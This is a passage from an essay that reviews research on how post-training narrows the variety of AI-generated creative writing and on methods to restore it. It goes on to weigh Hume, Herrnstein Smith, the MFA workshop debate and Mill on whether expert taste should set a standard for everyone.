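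In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) make this kind of comparison for solutions to climate change. They took base and post-trained versions from eight families of models, asked for the best solution in 64 wordings, and collected 50 answers to each. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics to see which became more or less common after post-training. The method can show which ideas post-training favors, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of SFT, and it measures what models write rather than what people do with it.

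There is better evidence that a preference built into a model can spread to its users. 刘 describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed a writing assistant to favor a positive or negative view of social media. The assistant's view affected what people wrote, and it still affected their opinions in a survey weeks later. The slant came from an instruction rather than a reward, but the researchers controlled which view the model favored, unlike in the comparisons between AI users and non-users.

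*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of training on human preferences. Participants wrote argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had tuned using human feedback. Essays by different people were significantly more alike when written with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the parts people wrote themselves were no less varied.

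Post-training probably explains the difference, since people used both models to write the same kind of essay, which rules out AI assistance in general and the use of a shared model. However, InstructGPT had learned from example answers as well as from a reward, and that reward was based on the ratings of hired annotators rather than members of a literary school. Researchers could test whether preference learning alone makes people's essays more alike by repeating the experiment with versions of OLMo 3 from before and after that stage.

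## Ways to keep variety in training and prompting

Developers can try to preserve variety by changing the training objective or the training data, and users can try by changing their prompts. Developers can also train separate models on different authors' work, so that no single standard applies to every model. Most tests of these remedies use small models and short texts.

### Changing what training maximizes

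GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward so that all good answers become equally likely. Developers first set a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks the one the starting model was most likely to give, called z here. Every good answer y then earns

R(z) + β × (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. The second term is a bonus for rare answers, just large enough to cancel the starting model's bias toward z.

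Take the earlier two-style example, with 60 percent restrained stories and 40 percent melodramas, and suppose the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, the threshold is 0.7, and each style counts as a single answer. Restraint keeps its reward of 1.0, while the reward for melodrama rises to 1.0 + β × log(0.6/0.4). The odds of restraint at the optimum become

(0.6/0.4) × exp(−log(0.6/0.4)) = 1

Because β cancels out, the split is even however hard developers optimize.

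If the threshold were 0.9, however, melodrama would earn no bonus, and hard optimization would nearly eliminate it, as it does with the ordinary reward. For open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. If most of the top-scoring stories were restrained, few melodramas would earn the bonus. The bonus also grows with length, because each extra word makes a text less probable. Developers would therefore need to check that the model isn't just writing longer stories.

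In the task with two right numbers, many runs with the adjusted reward gave both about equally often. The chat results are weaker. The model averaged 4.14 or 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the form of the KL penalty, compared with 3.96 under ordinary GRPO. But the standard errors are about 0.25, and the embedding measure of variety did not improve. Quality did not seem to suffer, since a second reward model, not used in training, scored the answers higher than those from GRPO.

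Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead. The KL term equals cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the trained model's answers are under the starting model, minus entropy, which measures how spread out the trained model's answers are. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, γ, and maximizes

average reward + γ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

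The optimum is then proportional to π₀(y)^(β/γ) × exp(R(y)/γ). With β = 0.1, the share of restrained stories in the two-style example is 92 percent at γ = 0.1 (ordinary training), 77 percent at γ = 0.2, and 56 percent at γ = 1. The last figure is close to the 55 percent of comparisons in which raters would choose restraint.

A larger γ also makes bad answers more likely. Suppose a broken story scores one point below a good one and both were equally likely at the start. The good story would become about 22,000 times as likely as the broken one at γ = 0.1, but less than three times as likely at γ = 1. This helps explain why Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate settings.

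The researchers compared Soft Preference Learning with raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied text. Temperature changes the odds of each token separately, so errors can accumulate over a long text. If one token in a hundred were nonsense, only about 5 percent of 300-token stories would contain none. Soft Preference Learning changes the odds of whole answers instead. When the researchers asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code, while Soft Preference Learning produced new names in mostly readable sentences.

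The full test used Mistral 7B, with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and plotted each of three quality measures against each of three variety measures. Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary temperature sampling in all nine combinations, and in six of them it beat every sampling method tested. In mathematics, it helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, but ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium ones.

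### Giving unusual examples more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the reward and the penalty but change how much each training pair counts in DPO. They weight each pair by the winning story's average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. They rescale these distances so that the most typical story for each prompt has a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1.

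The method can help only a style that wins some of its comparisons, and it could overcorrect. Suppose melodramas win 40 percent of their comparisons with restrained stories, and each win counts double because melodramas are unusual. The weighted results are then equivalent to a 57 percent preference for melodrama. If the two styles start out equally likely and β = 0.1, melodramas would make up about 95 percent of the output at the optimum, replacing restrained stories as the dominant style.

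Chung and colleagues increased variety by training Llama 3.1 8B on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using readers' votes to determine the preferred story in each pair. For a prompt about a frightened new king, GPT-4o wrote four stories about characters struggling with self-doubt. Two were about a newly crowned king, one was about a reluctant heir, and one was about a newly promoted manager. The newly trained model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to take a life, a family that hunts marine spirits, a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and a couple sheltering from a storm. Judging by its one-sentence summary, the last story has little to do with the prompt, so some of the added variety may come from straying from the prompt.

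Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four stories, reading summaries without knowing which model had written them. They always found the new model's sets more varied than GPT-4o's, and 68 percent of the time they also found the best story in the new model's set. But ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories also produced more variety than GPT-4o, so part of that result came from the data. The judges found the new model more varied than ordinary DPO in 62 percent of comparisons and less varied in 26 percent, though they agreed little with one another. The difference in quality between these two models was not statistically significant.

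The method also needs many stories for each prompt. When prompts had at most four, quality fell, probably because at least one story in four had no weight. Setting a minimum weight restored the quality but reduced the added variety.

Other methods reward variety directly. DARLING, much like *Forty Shades of Blue*, rewards an answer for both its quality and its difference from other answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* also gives the model special markers that stand for different kinds of answer, so developers can ask for each kind. *PRISM* (2026) has a similar aim and reports that such control preserved variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

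### Protecting the base model's range of subjects

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to let SFT change how a model writes without changing what it writes about. They split the base model's training documents into short passages and have another model add a few labels, such as topic, location and characters, before each one. The base model learns to predict the labels as well as the text. During SFT, the example answers also carry labels, but training ignores the model's errors in predicting them, so SFT doesn't directly train its choice of subject. When a user asks for a story, the model first generates labels and then writes a story based on them.

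They trained models of three sizes and measured the entropy of eight features of the models' stories, including genre, location and the main character's name. Higher entropy means more variety. The last column gives the share of ordinary SFT's loss of variety that the labels prevented.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with labels | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
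| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85 percent is the best result among the three model sizes, but the labels helped at every size. Average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed close to those of ordinary SFT, within about 1.4 points. In ratings by a model judge, the stories were also more varied at a given level of quality.

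The main drawback is that developers who want the full benefit would need to label the base model's training data and train it again. When Springer and colleagues used labels only during SFT, entropy at 1 billion parameters rose only from 6.64 to 7.06. The largest model in the experiment is also tiny by current standards, so the method may work differently at the scale of a commercial assistant.

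The labels also leave most matters of craft to SFT. One of the labeled model's stories is set in Baghdad, a setting that a model trained with ordinary SFT might rarely choose. But if the SFT examples all came from one school of writers, the model could learn to tell stories about Baghdad and Ohio in the same restrained prose. Springer and colleagues suggest labeling whatever should vary, so developers could add a label for narrative tradition if the labeling model could recognize different traditions.

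### Matching the variety of a particular group

A model's answers can vary too much as well as too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model with the people it is supposed to represent. It divides how often two of the model's answers match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model varies too little, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

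Suppose 60 percent of a group's stories are restrained and 40 percent are melodramatic. Two random stories share a style 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). The ratio of a model's matching rate to the group's is 1.64 if the model writes 92 percent restrained stories and 0.96 if it splits its output evenly. An adjustment that makes all good answers equally likely would therefore slightly overstate this group's variety.

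Skobelev and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth started close to the human level of 1. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 examples of people's answers, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Smaller amounts of data sometimes moved a model further from that level. On one survey, the fourth model's ratio rose to 2.22 before recovering.

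For computer programs, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Two of the four models wrote programs that varied more than human solutions, and two wrote programs that varied less. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four ratios toward 1.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence from OLMo 3, where SFT removed most of the variety in fiction. The results probably differ because OLMo 3 learned from other models' answers, while the models in this experiment learned from thousands of people. Springer and colleagues found that training on more SFT examples made stories less varied, as one would expect if the examples were narrow. A fine-tuned model reproduces the variety in its data, so a large collection of stories from one school could at best teach it that school's range.

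Stories may also need far more data than surveys. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two matching rates cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the group's answers and the model's. This bound is useful when the divergence is small, as it can be for a question with five options. But a 500-token story with an average divergence of only 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 5. The bound is then above 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

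### Asking for several answers

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it for more than one answer. In Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives its most likely joke, but its most likely response to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a varied set. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would actually tell each joke.

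The table compares three ways to get several answers. The first three rows show an embedding-based measure of variety, averaged across models, and the last three show people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different two answers were.

| Measure | Separate requests | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
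| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list of answers with probabilities made variety 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as separate requests did, by the embedding measure. A list without probabilities achieved 59 to 89 percent of that improvement. In people's ratings, the probabilities mattered more for stories, where a list without them made almost no difference. Those ratings come from only 90 pairs of answers for each kind of writing.

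Zhang and colleagues also report that the method recovers 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. The standard version lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models. Asking the model to think step by step first avoided this loss of quality on larger models and increased variety further. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Verbalized Sampling was no better than asking for a long list of answers. The researchers counted the distinct answers, weighted each by its quality, and divided the total by the best possible score. For 50 answers to open-ended requests, GPT-4o scored 11.0 percent when asked to list every answer it could, 8.7 percent when also asked for probabilities, and 7.3 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0, 9.2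 and 9.1 percent. On simpler questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country, adding probabilities raised Llama's score slightly and lowered GPT-4o's.

The two papers contradict each other less than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues included quality in their score, asked for longer lists and tested only two models, one of them small. In both papers, asking for several answers at once produced more variety than asking for one at a time, but the benefit of adding probabilities seems to depend on the task and the model.

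Asking for lists can also lower quality. Liu and colleagues found that 18 open models gave an average of 13.7 distinct answers out of 50 when asked for one answer at a time, compared with 27.8 when they listed as many as they could. Average quality, as scored by a reward model, fell from 4.9 to 3.7. In a separate set of requests, listed answers were about two thirds shorter, and those later in a list tended to be worse. Listing may harm five full stories more than five one-line ideas, which fit easily into a list.

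A better prompt is unlikely to undo all the effects of training. Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their OLMo 3 experiments that the loss lies in the trained model itself. Springer and colleagues tested prompting more directly, using Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. They tried asking for ideas first and asking for several different stories in one conversation. Asking for several stories helped more, but with every method the finished models remained much less diverse than their base models. This is consistent with the 66.8 percent figure, which means that a third of the base model's diversity was still missing.

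A prompt also helps only the people who use it. A company could add the instruction automatically and show each user one answer picked at random from the list. If users chose for themselves, many might pick the same favorite, and their stories would be alike again.

### Training on one author at a time

Using several models can also add variety. Liu and colleagues found that no single model gave the best range of answers to every request. Choosing the best of 18 models for each request would have raised the average score from 23.8 to 33.0 percent, and a program they trained to predict the best model reached 26.3 percent. But one reward model scored the quality of all the answers, so the program learned to find variety that this reward model scored highly.

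*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* tests models that each imitate a different author. The researchers chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. MFA-trained writers and three AI models followed the same instructions to write excerpts of up to 450 words in each author's style. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of these authors and had it write excerpts again.

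MFA-trained and general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts but never judged their own. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI text.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
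| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI excerpt 74 percent of the time, the odds are about 2.9 to 1. The study divides these odds by the odds of choosing the human excerpt, which squares them and gives a ratio of about 8. MFA-trained readers clearly preferred the fine-tuned model's imitation of style but only modestly preferred its quality.

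Fine-tuning also removed many of the habits that make AI prose recognizable. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for part of the MFA-trained readers' dislike of flagged text, but afterwards they made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that a model can write outside the usual assistant style without losing the approval of trained readers. It is weaker evidence of variety, because the researchers didn't measure how much the 30 models' excerpts differed from one another or whether any one model repeated itself. The instructions also specified the content in detail, so the study couldn't show whether the models would invent different plots.

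The choice of authors limits what such models can represent. All 50 had won or been finalists for major prizes. The researchers used English translations for those who write in other languages, such as Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. They used only one translator for each of these authors, so the models may have learned the translator's style as much as the author's. Traditions passed on mainly through speech or performance have no complete works to train on.

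Fine-tuning a model this way and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3 percent of what the MFA-trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. This does not include the work of turning the output into a coherent novel.

The low cost is also part of the copyright problem. When an American court decides whether unlicensed copying is fair use, the fourth factor it considers is the copying's effect on the original work's market or value. A model that writes like a living novelist could attract some of her readers without repeating any of her sentences. The researchers argue that their results are directly relevant to this factor. Authors have filed dozens of lawsuits against AI companies over the use of their books.

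However, the study compared the models with MFA-trained imitators rather than the original authors, and it measured preferences for short excerpts, not sales. It shows that a cheap substitute is possible, but not how many readers would buy one. If developers need permission to train on books, some authors may refuse. Using only books whose copyright has expired would avoid this problem but leave out most living writers.

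### More varied outputs or more traditions

A model's output can become more varied without representing more traditions. Suppose the group that writes 60 percent restrained stories and 40 percent melodramas gets a model that reverses those percentages. Two of the model's stories share a style 52 percent of the time, as often as two of the group's, so its ratio in the test by Skobelev and colleagues is a perfect 1 even though the model favors melodrama and the group favors restraint. The researchers therefore also check how closely the model's answers match the group's.

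Most of the other tests measure only the distance between outputs or count how many are distinct, but Springer and colleagues include cultural context among the eight features they measure. Their main result averages all eight, so new names and locations could raise it even if the cultural context barely changed. The labels for cultural context also come from a language model, which may base them on a tradition's place names and food.

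To test a model on more traditions, researchers could collect stories from writers in each one and ask readers who know the tradition whether the model's attempts belong to it. They could then compare how often each tradition appears in response to open requests with how well the model writes in it when users ask for it by name. If a model was trained on one school's taste, an embedding model might rate its melodrama as very different from its restrained stories, while people who love melodrama might still see it as a restrained writer's idea of one.

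## Whether expert taste can be a standard for everyone

Developers who train a model on professional writers' judgments assume that some people judge writing better than others. David Hume gave the classic defense of that assumption in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). The essay also describes differences in taste that no expert can settle.

### Hume's true judges

Hume points out that people don't consistently apply the proverb that it is pointless to argue about taste. The argument for the proverb is that a belief can be false because it is about something outside the mind, but a feeling of pleasure isn't about anything beyond itself, so readers can respond to a poem differently without any of them being mistaken. Hume agrees that beauty is a feeling rather than a quality of the poem, but he notes that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would seem as absurd as someone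 who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

His explanation is that some qualities in a work are naturally suited to please people, and that some people are better at noticing them. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

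For Hume, a true judge has good sense, practice, experience of comparing different kinds of work, freedom from prejudice, and delicacy of taste, which is the wine tasters' ability to notice small things. He thinks few people have all five qualities, and he calls the joint verdict of those who do "the true standard of taste and beauty". He thinks their verdict matters to everyone else because human minds work in much the same way, so the judges feel what other readers would feel without inexperience or prejudice. He compares this to flavor, which a healthy person judges better than someone with a fever. His evidence is that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later.

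Critics have called Hume's argument circular, since it can seem to define good books as the ones good judges like and good judges as people who like good books. Hume says that whether somebody has the five qualities is a question of fact. This answers the objection for practice, because anyone can check how much a judge has read without first deciding which books are good. It answers the objection less well for delicacy, because Hume says the best test of delicacy is to appeal to models that many nations and ages have approved. A judge who disliked those models would fail the test even if the dislike was justified.

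Some of Hume's own judgments show how hard it is to avoid prejudice. He thought Joseph Addison was as obviously superior to John Bunyan as Milton was to Ogilby. Bunyan was a tinker who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, which probably has many more readers today than Addison's essays. Hume also calls the Quran a "wild and absurd performance". A defender of his theory could say that these judgments count as prejudice by Hume's own standard. But if every expert on a panel had the same prejudice, their agreement would make it look like good judgment.

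Hume also allows for differences in taste that don't come from a defect in anyone. One source is temperament. Some people like concise writing and others like ornament, and preferences can change with age, so a reader's favorite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. The other source is the customs of one's own period and country, which is why comedy is hard to appreciate in another. Hume calls preferences of temperament "innocent and unavoidable" and thinks a critic is wrong to approve of only one style and condemn the rest. A preference for restraint over melodrama seems to be a preference of temperament, at least when both stories are well made.

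### Where an averaged reward differs

*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out that Hume's essay contains two standards, the general rules of art and the joint verdict. AI developers also use both, writing rules into rubrics and collecting verdicts as preference data. But a reward averaged over experts differs from Hume's standard in several ways.

The writers who edited the LAMP paragraphs qualified as judges through MFA programs. That is reasonable evidence of practice, but little evidence about whether they were free of their profession's prejudices. They were also all fairly young. If Hume is right that readers tend to prefer Ovid when young and Horace later, a reward trained on these writers' choices partly reflects what people like at their age.

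An average also produces a result when the judges disagree, and those writers agreed with one another only modestly. Hume says no standard can decide between well-qualified judges who remain divided because their temperaments differ. The Bradley-Terry formula would still give the majority's favorite a higher score, and optimizing hard for that score would magnify the difference.

A reward closer to Hume's theory would score one story above another only if judges of different ages, temperaments and countries all preferred it. Restrained and melodramatic stories would then often earn equal scores, but this would not correct the starting model's bias.

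Hume also wants his judges to read a work more than once, because some showy writing pleases at first and then becomes tiresome. He trusts admiration more when it has lasted for centuries. Raters usually compare two texts only once, so their choices can't show whether a text's appeal would last.

The most important difference is that Hume's critics judge works that already exist, while a reward helps determine what a model will write. Ranking Milton above Ogilby is no reason to want every new poem to resemble Milton's. Even if a panel's ranking were correct, developers could not learn from it how often a model should write each kind of story.

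### Communities and individual readers

In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), the literary scholar Barbara Herrnstein Smith rejects Hume's starting point. She argues that a work's value depends on what particular people need from it, and that these needs vary with their circumstances and communities. In her view, theorists like Hume, who compares poor judges to people with a fever, assume from the start that an established group's taste is healthy and explain everyone else's as a defect.

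Smith also explains Homer's long survival differently, as partly a result of his earlier success. Schools teach the *Iliad*, scholars edit it and later writers allude to it, so each generation grows up in a culture Homer helped shape and learns to value what he offers. Something similar could happen with a popular AI model if people read so much of its prose that they come to expect good writing to sound that way.

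Smith argues that a judgment can be better for a given group and purpose, as a good guide to children's books is better for a parent than a good guide to epic poetry. Critics usually object that her view leaves no way to call any judgment better than another, an inference she calls a fallacy. Her view fits the finding that MFA-trained readers and general readers had opposite preferences between human writing and prompted AI writing, since the two groups may want different things from a story. It fits less well with Hume's wine tasters, who noticed something real that the others had missed. Similarly, when an editor spots a contradiction in a plot, readers with different purposes may all be glad to have it fixed.

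Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, applies the objection to individuals. Responding to a proposal to train a model on the judgments of professional editors and literary scouts, he argues that there is no single quality for them to measure, and that changing the raters only changes whose tastes developers average. He compares the result to a suit that is cut to fit everybody and so may not fit anyone.

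In a simple example, half of a model's readers rate a melodrama 9 out of 10 and a restrained story 3, the other half do the reverse, and everyone rates a bland compromise 7. The melodrama and the restrained story both average 6, so a reward based on average ratings favors the compromise, even though each reader could have been given a story they rate 9. If editors who all love restraint did the rating instead, the restrained story would average 9, but half the readers would get a story they rate 3. Asking the original readers to choose between pairs of stories would not solve the problem either. If they always picked the one they liked better, each story would win half its comparisons, and the reward model would score all three equally.

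Branwen says he asked the developer of a major image generator how much of the variation in its ratings came from differences between individual raters. The developer didn't know and seemed never to have considered the question. A developer could measure this by having people judge the same pairs of images twice, some weeks apart. If random error were the only cause of disagreement, two raters would agree about as often as one rater repeats an earlier choice. If people repeated their own choices 90 percent of the time but matched one another only 65 percent of the time, most of the disagreement would come from differences in taste.

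Branwen would rather condition a model on each individual's preferences. This would help readers who know what they like, but people also learn to like new things. Hume observes that many readers have only a faint sense of beauty on their own but enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out. A model that gave them only what they already preferred would never show them such passages. Averaged preferences are still useful for ruling out writing that almost nobody wants, such as a story that stops making sense halfway through.

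### The writing workshop as an earlier test

American universities began spreading one profession's standards for fiction long before AI. According to Childress and Gerber, the Iowa Writers' Workshop, founded in 1936, was the first MFA program in creative writing, and other programs adopted its method of having students critique one another's work.

Mark McGurl (2011), in *The Program Era*, argues that postwar American fiction makes sense only in relation to creative writing programs and the growth of mass higher education. He associates "write what you know" and "show don't tell" with the years up to 1960, and "find your voice" with 1960 to 1975. The programs' standards therefore changed as new teachers and students arrived, whereas a finished reward model changes only when developers retrain it.

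In *A Response to Elif Batuman*, which answers a hostile review, McGurl says that creative writing programs took an existing interest in narrative point of view, made it teachable, and passed it on to unprecedented numbers of students through anthologies such as *Points of View*. He also credits the programs with opening literary achievement to new social groups, and says that their emphasis on craft always coexisted with its opposite, as in David Foster Wallace's sprawling *Infinite Jest*. Times Higher Education's review *The Program Era* gives the example of Stanford, where Wallace Stegner taught both Ken Kesey and N. Scott Momaday, who was writing novels about Native American life.

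On McGurl's account, a common training can add variety by giving more people the means to write. AI tools could do the same if they help people who would otherwise have written nothing. But Stegner's students could argue with him and write something he disliked, and each had their own material. A thousand people who ask one model for "a story" may contribute very little of their own.

Eric Bennett, who graduated from the Iowa workshop, is much more critical. In *How Iowa Flattened Literature*, excerpted by Bunk, he traces the workshop's influence through its graduates, who founded more than half of the roughly 50 second-wave programs. His book *Workshops of Empire* (2015) connects the workshops' taste to the Cold War. Stegner argued in 1950 that treating people as units in a logistics problem had led to Nazism and Stalinism, and that literature protected democracy by showing people as distinct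 individuals. Bennett thinks this view left a lasting preference for the personal and concrete over ideas. Rain Taxi's review of the book describes the result as an almost religious emphasis on the senses.

The CIA connection is the best-known part of Bennett's case and also the weakest. In 1967 Paul Engle, who had directed the workshop, received money for international writing at Iowa from a CIA front foundation. Christopher Merrill, the director of Iowa's International Writing Program, replied that the grant was for $7,000 over two years and was one of thousands of gifts that Engle raised. Merrill also quotes Bennett as calling the connection "a useful symbol" rather than a substantive fact. The rest of Bennett's argument doesn't depend on the CIA. Still, a rule with a political origin may be good advice, so the history mainly undermines the idea that the workshops' standards were neutral.

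Matthew Salesses, a novelist and writing teacher, makes that point about craft in general in *Craft in the Real World* (2021). The Brooklyn Rail's *Matthew Salesses's Craft in the Real World* (2021) quotes his remark that "the ideology of craft is to hide its ideology". In PEN America's *The PEN Ten*, he explains that craft is a set of cultural expectations. Teachers often tell students to write "said" and "asked" because readers don't notice these words. Readers overlook them because they have seen them so often, so the rule depends on what those readers have read. Typicality bias in AI raters involves the same effect of familiarity.

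"Show, don't tell" depends on shared expectations too. The Kenyon Review's *In Defense of Show Don't Tell* (2018), which supports the rule, reports the writer Cecilia Tan's argument that it works only when writer and reader make the same assumptions about the world. If a character lowers her eyes when her father speaks, one reader may see respect and another guilt. A writer addressing both may have to tell them which it is. According to a review in the Sydney Review of Books, Salesses sees the emphasis on conflict, cause-and-effect plots, and characters whose actions move the story forward as an expression of one way of being in the world. AI stories already use such characters more than human stories do.

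Salesses's argument also challenges Hume's view that practice sharpens perception. In Zhang's interview *Pure Craft is a Lie*, Salesses says that people acquire their expectations from books and school, so practice could also train them to prefer whatever their teachers assigned. Practice probably does both. A workshop graduate may be better at noticing an accidental change of tense, which anyone can then confirm, much as the key in the barrel confirmed what Hume's wine tasters had noticed. The graduate may also have learned to dislike a narrator who explains a feeling, and that preference can't be confirmed in the same way.

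A teacher can accept this argument and still teach the rules, because writers need to know the conventions their readers share. But the argument does rule out presenting those conventions as good writing for everyone. A general-purpose reward presents them that way by default when it scores every story without information about its intended readers.

### What a comparison of 400 novels found

In a 2016 article for The Atlantic, Richard Jean So and Andrew Piper used computers to test the workshops' influence. *MFA novels prefer names like Ruth, Pete, Bobby, Charlotte, and Pearl* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes their method and many of their results. The two researchers collected 200 novels from the previous 15 years by graduates of more than 20 leading MFA programs, and about as many by authors without an MFA. The New York Times had reviewed all the novels in the second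 group.

So and Piper compared 200 novels by graduates with 200 by other writers and found little difference in style or theme, although graduates wrote slightly more about family and home. A program trained to tell the two groups apart by their words was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Men were the protagonists in 61 percent of the graduates' novels and 65 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size.

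The 67 percent result indicates a real difference, though So and Piper treat it as a poor one. Even if they tested the program on only 100 novels, guessing would score that high less than once in a thousand tries. But the difference in wording is too small to reliably predict whether a novel's author has an MFA.

That is weak evidence against homogenization, because the comparison measures the difference between the two groups rather than the variety within them. The groups would look the same if the workshops had no influence, but also if the workshops had influenced all literary fiction, including novels by people who never enrolled. Electric Literature's *MFA vs. CPU* gives an example of how workshops could influence writers without MFAs. Akhil Sharma, who was in the group without MFAs, had studied with established novelists as an undergraduate, held a writing fellowship at Stanford and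 taught in an MFA program.

Electric Literature also objects that publishers had already selected every book in the study. Many people enroll to write the kind of novel that large publishers buy and The New York Times reviews, so the groups may be alike because the same editors chose them. Comparing the graduates' novels with self-published romances might have shown a much larger gap. Like choosing training images by aesthetic score, the editors' selection narrows the collection before anyone compares what is in it.

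A graduate who responded in The Kenyon Review's *Straddling the MFA Divide* (2016) gave a simpler explanation, that two or three years of study don't fundamentally change a writer. She said her classmates wrote very different stories and nobody pushed them toward one style. A reviewer once dismissed her first collection as a typical product of the MFA system, although it came out two years before she enrolled. Critics can evidently see workshop influence where there was none. Comparing the same writers' work before and after a program, including manuscripts that publishers rejected, would be a better test than either her experience or So and Piper's figures.

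### What is lost when variety falls

Even if training on expert taste makes writing more alike, someone still has to explain why that is bad. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society needs "different experiments of living". People are fallible, so the customary way of doing something may not be the best, and nobody will discover this unless someone tries another way. A good custom may also suit most people but not everyone. Mill remarks that a man can't find a coat that fits unless someone makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. Branwen later made a similar complaint about the suit. Finally, Mill thinks that people who follow custom only because it is custom get no practice in judging and choosing for themselves.

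One objection is that variety has no worth when the work is bad. The base version of OLMo 3 wrote far more varied stories than the finished models did, but a model judge nearly always rated the base model's stories worse, and few readers would want them back. Even Mill concedes that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them.

But his argument depends on only a few successes, provided that people can recognize and keep them. Imagine that a conventional story always scores 7, while an experimental one has a 5 percent chance of scoring 9 and otherwise scores 3. Someone with time for one story should choose the conventional one, since the experiments average only 3.3. A culture that tries a hundred experiments has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one 9. A reward model that could recognize the successes would also score them above the conventional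 stories. The danger is that training would remove work whose merit the raters can't yet see, before other readers had a chance to disagree.

Mill was also concerned with how people live. A thousand unusual stories that a model generates and nobody reads are not experiments in his sense, and a repetitive model would do little harm by his standard if people kept writing in their own ways. The evidence that people's own essays and stories become more alike when they use AI therefore strengthens his argument.

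The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another possible loss in *Value Capture* (2024). Value capture happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions by that simplified version. For example, someone takes up exercise for health and ends up pursuing a daily step count. This differs from the familiar problem of a measure no longer tracking what it was supposed to measure. A runner with an injured knee may know that more steps are bad for her health, but value capture has still occurred if she now cares more about the steps than about her health.

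A writing tool that displayed a quality score could affect a novelist in the same way. She might first use the score to find weak sentences, and later delete a strange passage she loved because it lowered the score. Nguyen worries mainly that people hand over part of the work of deciding what matters to them. Institutions design measures for easy comparison across many people, so a measure is unlikely to suit any one person's life especially well. A score that rewarded several styles would preserve more variety, but it could still capture her values because she would be writing for the score.

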